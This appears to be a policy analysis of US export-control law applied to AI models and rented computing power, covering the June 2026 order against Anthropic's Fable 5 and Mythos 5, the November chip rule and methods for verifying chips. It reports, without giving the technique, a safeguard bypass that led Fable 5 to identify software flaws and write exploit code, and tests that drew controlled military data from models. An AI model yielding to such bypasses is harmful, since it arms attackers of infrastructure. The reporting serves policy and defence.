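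For years BIS held that remote use is not an export. BIS (2009) advised that selling computing capacity over the internet falls outside the regulations, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Its 2011 opinion did not treat a cloud company as the exporter of a customer's controlled data when the company's foreign network administrators might see that data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) summarised the agency's position as making the cloud user generally responsible for compliance. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software, so a foreign government could use certain restricted encryption programs without a license as long as the programs stayed on an American server. DeButts (2014) wrote that this completed the guidance on how cloud companies could lawfully serve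 customers abroad. Data centres could therefore rent Chinese companies chips that required a license to ship to China.

The 2009 opinion also contains an exception that may matter more for use prohibitions than its main conclusion. A separate rule forbids Americans and American companies to perform any service without a license if they know it will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS said that this rule applies to cloud computing even though the service isn't an export, and that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can break the rule without being certain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the ban on supporting such weapons holds even when none of the goods, software or technology involved is subject to export controls. American law has therefore had a purpose-based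 control on computing services since at least 2009. It covers only a few kinds of weapon, and extending it to attacks on power grids would probably take an act of Congress, but a legislature could copy its structure without first deciding what counts as an export.

The Commerce Department took another route in June 2026. In a letter to Anthropic, it treated access to a model through an API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, as a "release" that needs a license. The department cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about items that might be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating the model itself as a controlled item and treating access to it as an export are both novel.

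There is a respectable case for the government's reading. The earlier opinions dealt with a customer who sends in his own data, has a program process it, and gets the result back, whereas a model can send him knowledge he never had. If an American engineer explained over the telephone how to build a controlled guidance system, the call could be an export, and it is hard to see why the same explanation should be exempt because a model wrote it. The 2014 opinion even accepted that there "may be export of technology" in cloud services, though not of software. The opinions are also narrow. The 2009 opinion warns that a change in the facts may change the legal duties, and nobody was then asking about a service that could write working attack code. Cremean adds that Congress deliberately drafted the 2018 act broadly, with emerging technologies in mind, and that courts tend to uphold the agencies'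 decisions on exports.

This argument justifies controlling only certain answers, but the letter controlled all use. A foreign customer who asks the model to tidy up a contract receives no guidance technology. Controlled technology also has to meet the "required" test, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify any item for which the two models were required. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the license requirement applied to every foreign person in the world. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Companies had also relied on the three opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website.

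Opponents also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add remote access to the activities that BIS may license and punish, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. They argue that the bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had this power. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill would apply where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, shows that supporters were still pressing for it in late June. The government could answer that legislators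 often confirm a power whose existence people dispute, and that a bill one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what a different Congress meant in 2018.

BIS's conduct in November is mixed evidence of whether it considers remote use an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. If BIS had been convinced that remote use was already an export, it would have had less need to regulate it through the chips. But Morrison Foerster reports that the same rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, so BIS hasn't fully accepted the limits of its earlier opinions.

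Under the current regulations, the opponents seem to have the better argument about access in general, while the government has the better one about particular answers. A state that wants to license access to models should say so in its legislation. Otherwise a provider may not learn that its ordinary business needs a license until the letter arrives. Hoefer worries that a series of such letters can become a general rule without the public consultation that rulemaking normally involves.

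### Answers as controlled information

Export law can apply to a model's output even if using the model is not an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing definitions cover such output because they depend on what the information is for, not how it was produced. A detailed schematic of a missile guidance system is controlled technical data whether an engineer or a model drew it.

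The Law Reform Institute, whose work the article presents, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers. It asked them about several categories of military equipment, with help from an expert on the US arms-export rules. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. They didn't build anything from the answers, so the test shows that models can produce text resembling controlled data, but not how much of it would work. This also matters legally, because a wrong design, however confidently presented, may not be "required" for making anything, and an official may not be able to tell without engineering work.

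A manufacturer classifies a milling machine once, before shipping the first unit, and the classification holds for every later one. An AI provider can't classify answers in advance, because the model produces each one on request and the next request may be different. According to Just Security, classifying technical information properly usually takes an expert hours. A model has to answer in seconds. The restrictions also depend on who receives the information and where. The same text might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. The user may also have lied about their location.

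The exception for published information covers only some of what a model produces, even though models learn largely from public text. An answer that repeats a textbook is probably exempt. But a model can also combine scattered public facts into a working procedure that nobody has published, and sending an answer to one customer doesn't publish it. The arms-export rules are stricter about what counts as public, so the same web page may count as public under the dual-use rules but not the arms-export rules.

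Applying export controls also requires deciding who the exporter is. Just Security argues that it should be the company that develops and runs the model, because that company decides who may use it and with what safeguards. This seems to conflict with the 2009 opinion, which held that a cloud provider doesn't export the data its customers generate. The two can perhaps be reconciled by asking where the knowledge came from. A customer who simulates his own rocket on rented computers already has the design, while one who asks a model to design the rocket gets it from the provider's product. Many real cases will fall in between, such as when an engineer uploads a half-finished design and asks the model to find the mistake.

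Civil penalties for export violations don't depend on fault, so a provider could be liable for an answer that a customer obtained by trickery. The provider can't reliably classify each answer, and refusing everything near a controlled subject would ruin the model for users such as aerospace students and chip engineers. The article recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere. A use prohibition with a knowledge test like the one in the draft rule on critical infrastructure would be milder, because it wouldn't penalize a provider that had no reason for suspicion.

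The article also calls for officials to consider whether foreign models can produce the same information. Hoefer describes this as a choice between two theories of control. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if the model materially adds to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, it restricts any model that has a sensitive capability. The first keeps controls rare but requires officials to have up-to-date knowledge of the world's models. The second is easier to administer and could reach nearly every advanced model. Defenders of the second argue, with some force, that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Officials can look up which foreign firms sell an equivalent machine tool, but to compare models' answers they would have to put the same questions to the foreign models and judge the replies.

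Some of the most sensitive answers go only to a developer's own staff, who use models before release, often with fewer safeguards. Many of the researchers are foreign nationals, and if one of them obtains controlled information from an internal model, the company may have made a deemed export inside its office. Existing methods of export control work fairly well for this problem. Universities and defence companies already use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access records and regular audits, and Just Security recommends them for AI developers too.

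Screening and records help less when the model produces something nobody knew before. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a mathematical weakness in a cipher that banks rely on. No official could have put that weakness on a control list beforehand. The developer could warn the government and keep the weakness secret, but that would be largely the developer's decision.

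Export law would be an awkward substitute for the developer's discretion. It might restrict sending the method to a foreign colleague, but the exception for published information would probably apply if the developer published the method in full. Secrecy might not last long either, because another developer's model could find the same weakness. Once such a model was on sale, a customer might be able to get the method just by asking for it. Safeguards against such requests would have to distinguish attackers from cryptographers testing a replacement, even though both may ask the same question.

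## Licensing access to models and computing power

Under a licensing system, a supplier needs a government's permission to serve a customer, and the government can later withdraw that permission. The United States has required licenses to export advanced chips for years. In June 2026 it also began requiring a license for two AI models, a rule that lasted eighteen days, and in November it extended chip licensing to the computing power that data centres abroad rent to Chinese companies. Neither of the 2026 measures banned a particular use of AI, but they are the best evidence so far of how licensing works for access to models and computing power.

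### The steps of a license

Under US law, an exporter needs a license when a listed item is going to a certain destination, when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use, or when the exporter has received an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Officials can issue these letters quickly because they don't have to write a general rule first. Each letter binds only the company that receives it.

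The exporter then applies to BIS, describing the item, naming the buyer, any middlemen and the end user, and stating the end use. BIS passes the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally have 30 days to recommend an answer. Under a 1995 executive order, the government should decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant. If the departments disagree, the case goes to more senior officials and, in principle, to the President. An applicant who faces a refusal gets the reasons and 20 days to reply.

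Approvals often come with conditions. Under BIS's January 2026 rule on selling chips to China (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter has to show that it won't ship more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and that making the chips won't take factory capacity away from American users. A laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips before they leave. Officials can check these three conditions from documents and tests inside the United States. The rule also requires buyers to screen their remote users, which is harder to check because the screening takes place in a foreign data centre after the chips have arrived, so officials mostly have to trust the buyer.

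American exporters must keep their records for five years. A license usually lasts four years, and then the exporter has to apply again, so officials can review how the buyer behaved. BIS can suspend or revoke a license without notice, though that stops only further shipments.

Applying for a separate license for each order is slow for customers that buy often. Under BIS's validated end-user program, officials vet a buyer once, and exporters can then ship to it without individual licenses. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS expanded the program to data centres, but they must first meet strict standards for physical security and cybersecurity.

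### A license to test a power grid

The draft rule on critical infrastructure forbids supplying AI for an attack, and most suppliers could comply without applying for a license. Licensing every user of a hosted model would be unworkable, since a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users.

Licensing makes more sense for the few transactions in which a customer gets a model that is very good at breaking into computers, without its usual safeguards. Anthropic already limits such access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to selected partners for defensive security work. A law could require a license to supply models like Mythos 5 but not models like Fable 5.

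Suppose a Danish security firm has a contract to test the control systems of a Portuguese grid operator. The model's provider would apply for the license, naming the firm's owners, the employees who will use the model, the systems they may attack and the dates of the test, and attaching the operator's written permission. Officials who license machine tools know little about control systems, so a cybersecurity agency and the energy regulator should also review the application. The most useful thing these reviewers could do is probably to call the operator and ask whether the contract is real. They would also have to decide in much less than 90 days. An operator that suspects an intruder in its network needs the test within days, so the law should allow an emergency license that takes effect immediately, with the full review afterwards.

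The licence conditions could restrict access to the named employees, require the provider to block requests about any system that isn't on the list, and require the firm to report every flaw to the operator. Record-keeping is harder than it is for goods, because five years of complete requests and answers would catalogue the grid's weaknesses and could be stolen. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A regulator could accept a similar period for the full text and require the provider to keep names, times and target systems for longer.

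The license should expire with the testing contract. Revoking it would be easy, since the provider can close the accounts in minutes, but a mistaken revocation could leave the operator with a half-finished test and a known vulnerability in its network, so the firm would need a way to have the decision reviewed within a day or so. A firm that tests two hundred utilities a year would need two hundred licenses. Validating the firm once, as BIS does with data centres, would save most of the paperwork, provided the firm still registered each operator's permission.

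This kind of licensing depends on the safeguards on the public version, because an attacker will try to bypass them instead of applying for a license. In June 2026, US officials decided that the safeguards on Fable 5 might fail.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

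On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without an "individually-validated license", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately, and covered the company's own foreign employees.

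According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the military-intelligence rule. Lawyers already doubted that using a hosted model is an export at all, and each provision had its own problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two House members from each party asked whether the department had carried out the interagency process and public notice that they read the Act as requiring before officials designate an emerging technology.

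Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality in real time. Internet addresses and payment cards would not have been enough, because American export rules treat a permanent resident of the United States as a domestic user regardless of citizenship, and a French tourist in Chicago as a foreign one. To block only foreign users, Anthropic would have needed each user's citizenship and immigration status. A provider could collect this information when people open accounts, but not from all its existing users in one evening.

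Anthropic also disputed the danger. It reviewed the Amazon report and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the test. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the model was not uniquely dangerous. On the public evidence, the bypass seems to have given attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

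Officials may have been more worried about a future, more serious bypass than about the one Amazon had found. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users can easily bypass the safeguards, the risks could be large enough that governments would intervene with any other technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. His answers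 don't show whether the government feared the bypass Amazon had found or a worse one.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the license requirement for the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The listed organisations included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

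Anthropic trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier will block techniques nobody has found yet. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

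CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why a flaw in them justified a worldwide order two weeks earlier.

On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then, Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, notify it of significant bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

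Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but BIS can issue an is-informed letter without their agreement. An application to export a few machine tools would therefore normally be reviewed by more departments than this order, which cut off two models worldwide. An emergency may justify skipping the review at first, but the departments could have reviewed the order in the following days, while it was in force. Nothing in Kessler's account suggests that they did.

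The courts did not review it either. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It disputed the department's authority and argued that the models' output counts as "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected in sanctions law. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. One of Legion's lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". No judge ruled on either of Lutnick's legal grounds, so the government can rely on both again.

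There is no public sign that Anthropic applied for the license that Lutnick demanded, or that BIS had criteria for granting one. The members of Congress asked on 18 June what the criteria were, how long a decision would take, and who would make it, most of which an ordinary license applicant can look up.

### Whether the United States now licenses models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the framework focuses on advanced hacking abilities and that benchmarks are to determine which models it covers. The order states that it does not authorise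 any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

OpenAI's next release tested how voluntary the arrangement was. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

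*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that all this amounts to licensing in everything but name. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early, and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to a request, but did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor. Officials have said much the same. Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who don't follow the executive order's path. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even after the license requirement for Mythos 5 had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which further partners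 could have it.

The first argument against the label is that no statute or regulation requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model, and the executive order disclaims any such requirement. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that the courts would immediately block any attempt. But the June letter did rely on a statute, and it was in full effect for over two weeks without a court ruling. The letter may still have been unlawful, but a developer that expects to lose weeks of sales may comply before a court rules.

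A better objection is that a licensing system has a trigger that companies can look up, an application, criteria, a deadline and written conditions, and the arrangement lacks most of these. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, but complains that nobody, including the administration, "knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

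So the United States seems to have a practice of prior approval, backed by the threat of an is-informed letter, but not yet a licensing system. This is a serious weakness for a use prohibition. Officials can delay a dangerous model, but because the practice is secret, providers can't learn from it which customers they must check or what they must do when a customer starts mapping a power grid. Other governments can't copy it either. Mayer Brown suggests a modest improvement under existing rules. Once BIS officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know the threshold.

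### The November rule on rented computing power

On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule that took effect the same day and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

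BIS already required a license to ship advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the company wanted to use them. BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the requirement to chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents "significant" computing power to these companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The usual exemption for minor American content does not apply, so the rule covers foreign-made servers even if the American chip is only a small part of the product.

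"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure BIS has used to classify chips since 2023. A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Reaching 12 million would take about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

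BIS wants to stop companies from training and running advanced models for military and intelligence work. Its threshold looks strict for training, since 760 H100s, which roughly reach it, would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, the old AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. But the threshold is far too high to stop an attack on a power grid. One server with eight H100s can run many capable open-weight models, and its total processing performance is about 127,000, roughly one percent of the limit. The rule doesn't cover an attacker who rents that server, even if he works for a Chinese company, and it doesn't cover an attacker who works for a French company no matter how much he rents.

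Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single whole. If an operator rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s in Malaysia, which score about 7.9 million, and another 300 at a linked site in Thailand, the total is about 12.6 million and the rule applies. If the developer instead rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, each operator's chips score about 11 million and seem to remain below the limit, although the developer has 2,100 chips. Closing that gap would require someone to add up a customer's rentals across companies, which no single operator can do.

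The way the rule handles later changes in a data centre's customers is more promising for a use prohibition. A data centre might buy chips to serve a Brazilian bank and rent them to a Chinese developer two years later. The owner or operator would then need a license, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS reviews applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". A machine tool's buyer can also break a condition years after the sale, but here the company renting out the chips must ask permission, and it knows when it takes on a new customer. A law against grid attacks could similarly require a data centre operator to seek permission when a customer moves into work on control systems.

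One exemption from the license requirement covers chips used for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show people. BIS considers these systems a lesser threat to national security. But the same chips can also train a language model, and knowing who the customer is doesn't show which use they are making of them. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore needs some evidence of what its customer is running. Under the November rule, this difficulty arises only with customers who claim the exemption, while a use prohibition creates it for every customer.

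The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries as long as the monthly reports on their chips are filed. BIS has threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, so a Chinese group can't avoid the rule simply by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule restricts access mainly by nationality and quantity, which are poor indicators of who might attack a power grid.

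### Licensing by several states

If only one state requires a license for a product, a customer it refuses can look for a supplier elsewhere. During the Cold War, the Western allies dealt with this through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and existed from 1950 to 1994 (Brockmann 2019, *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*). A member that wanted to allow the sale of an embargoed item had to bring the case to the committee, where any other member could block the sale.

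The veto made it difficult for a buyer refused by one member to buy from a more lenient one. It also let American officials hold up a French or German company's sale, which caused friction. The veto worked only if companies described their goods honestly. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. It had told Japanese officials that it was selling a simpler model, so the other members had no chance to object.

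The regimes that coordinate export controls today cannot veto individual sales. The four main ones are the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. All four work by consensus, and each member decides on licenses under its own law. As Brockmann explains, their commitments are only politically binding. Members tell each other about the licenses they refuse, and Wassenaar members also report some of the licenses they grant.

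A notice of denial is most useful when other members promise not to undercut it. In the nuclear, missile and chemical-biological regimes, if one member has refused a sale, another is expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers most computing technology, however, lets a member approve the sale without consulting anyone. For the more sensitive items, the member has to tell the others within 60 days if one of them had refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years.

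A COCOM for AI would need members who agree on whom to refuse. The United States and some of its allies might agree to refuse a common rival, but a prohibition on grid attacks should include China, which has strong models of its own. It is hard to imagine Washington and Beijing giving each other a veto over their companies' customers. Exchanging notices of denial would be easier for them to accept, and rivals can belong to the same regime, as the United States, Russia and China do in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Reaching consensus would still be slow. Brockmann reports complaints that the growing membership of export control regimes has made decisions harder, and notes that Brazil, China, India and Russia each remain outside at least one of them.

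Notices would also have to travel much faster. If an American provider refuses the supposed student who wanted a map of a utility's equipment, he can open an account with a provider in another country the same afternoon, and a notice that arrives 60 days later is useless. Most such refusals will come from providers closing accounts on their own initiative, not from governments denying licenses. States would have to require providers to report the serious cases and pass the reports on within hours. Because one provider's mistake on a shared list might shut out an honest student everywhere, entries would need a stated reason, an expiry date and a way to appeal.

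The promise not to undercut a refusal depends on recognising an "essentially identical" transaction. Officials can compare two milling machines by their accuracy and number of axes, but models from different companies have no common specification. One may be better at finding flaws while the other has weaker safeguards. Applying the refusal to the customer and the purpose would probably be easier, so that a person refused help with attacking a utility would be refused that help from any model.

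States would also have to agree on which transactions need a license. If the United States requires one for supplying a model like Mythos 5 and another country doesn't, the other country's officials will never receive an application to refuse or consult anyone about, even if their government keeps its promise not to undercut.

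## Checking where chips are, who has them and what they are for

An export license application names a buyer, a place and a purpose, any of which may be false. Export officials check these claims by collecting signed statements and visiting buyers. Visits are best for confirming the place, because an inspector can see whether a machine is there. But enforcing a prohibition on AI attacks against power grids depends mainly on confirming the purpose.

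### Statements and visits

In an end-use statement, the buyer names the final user, describes what the item is for, and usually promises not to pass it on without permission. Smugglers will sign these statements too, so a statement proves little by itself. But inspectors can compare it with what they find, and a buyer who lied in writing will find it harder to claim a misunderstanding.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a stronger document for some transfers. Its Schedule 3 includes chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that industry now uses to make plastics. Before a member state allows the export of such a chemical to a country outside the convention, it must get a certificate from that country's government, so a false certificate discredits the government as well as the buyer. The government must state the type and quantity of the chemical, its end use, and the end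 user's name and address. It must also state that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again.

Governments could issue similar certificates for the few AI transactions that need a license. If a foreign security firm wanted a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and said it was working for a power grid operator, its government could confirm that the firm exists and that the operator hired it. The certificate would be worthless if that government itself wanted to attack the grid.

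BIS tests buyers' statements through end-use checks. In a pre-license check, an officer visits the buyer before BIS decides on the license application. In a post-shipment verification, the officer checks whether the goods arrived and how the buyer is using them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist picks a suspicious shipment from the records and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then makes the visit and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the user is complying, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a breach, and "unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company.

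The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a license decision, although BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025. Export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, did about 88 percent of the checks. BIS had 11 of these officers in 2022 and 2023. By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's (2026) prepared testimony to a House committee.

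The main text of the annual report doesn't give the results of the checks. The best recent figures come from the Inspector General's audit, which covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 38 of them unfavorable, meaning officers found signs of a breach, and 94 unverified, meaning they couldn't establish the facts. Together these make up almost 20 percent of the checks, but BIS chose the shipments because they looked risky, so the figure doesn't show how often exports in general are diverted. The State Department runs separate checks on arms exports, and slightly under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

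BIS checks very few exports after they arrive. A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 174 post-shipment verifications for about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, or roughly one in ten thousand. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. The objection is fair, but the auditors also found that BIS had no systematic way of deciding which shipments to check. The eight specialists who chose the Russia-related checks searched millions of records largely by hand. One looked back 12 months, another looked back up to five years, and one didn't know the agency's targeting guidelines.

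BIS also failed to carry out or follow up on some of the checks it had ordered. Of 642 checks for China and Hong Kong over five years, 23 never took place, and managers learned this only from the auditors. When checks related to Russia and Belarus ended without verification, specialists were supposed to put the companies on a watch list within days so that officials would examine their next applications more closely. In one case this took 706 days, and the specialists never listed 15 companies.

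### Where the chips are

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten ways to check on exported AI chips. It rates how reliably each method would detect a violation and how much access it requires to the owner's premises or records. Avellar and Grunewald think each method could be in use within about a year.

| What it checks | Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
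|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing chips through shipping documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Location | On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Location | Remote inspection by fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Location | Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Location | Random requests to return chips | High | Relatively invasive |
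| Location | Measuring how quickly a chip replies to a server | High | Not invasive |
| User | Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| User | Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Use | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive |
| Use | Auditing how much computing a customer received | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A method rated "high" would be difficult for even a well-funded, state-backed buyer to evade, while a moderately resourced buyer could defeat a "low" method alone. The ratings are the authors' judgment, not test results. Three of the six methods for location get the top rating, and none of the others do. Ratings are lowest for methods that check use, which matters most for a use prohibition.

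Documents are the cheapest evidence of location. An auditor picks some chips and follows them through invoices, transport records and warehouse logs, any of which a smuggler can forge. A video walkthrough costs less than a visit, but software can now generate convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist. The auditor therefore asks the staff to do things they can't predict, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

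Random return requests would test a chip's location by making its owner hand it over for inspection. BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a central registry, which it would first have to create. Each chip's owner would then have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or similar office, which would check it and send it back.

The number of requests can be small even for a large fleet. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 95 percent chance of being where it should, so the chance that 60 chosen chips are all in place is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. BIS would therefore find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time, whether the fleet has ten thousand chips or a million. If only 1 percent are missing, BIS would find one only about 45 percent of the time with 60 requests, and would need about 300 requests to reach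 95 percent.

This calculation assumes that the registry is complete and that the owner can't pass off a substitute. Honest owners will also fail some requests, because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. If the registry were a year out of date, roughly a quarter of 60-chip samples would include a chip that the owner had legitimately thrown out.

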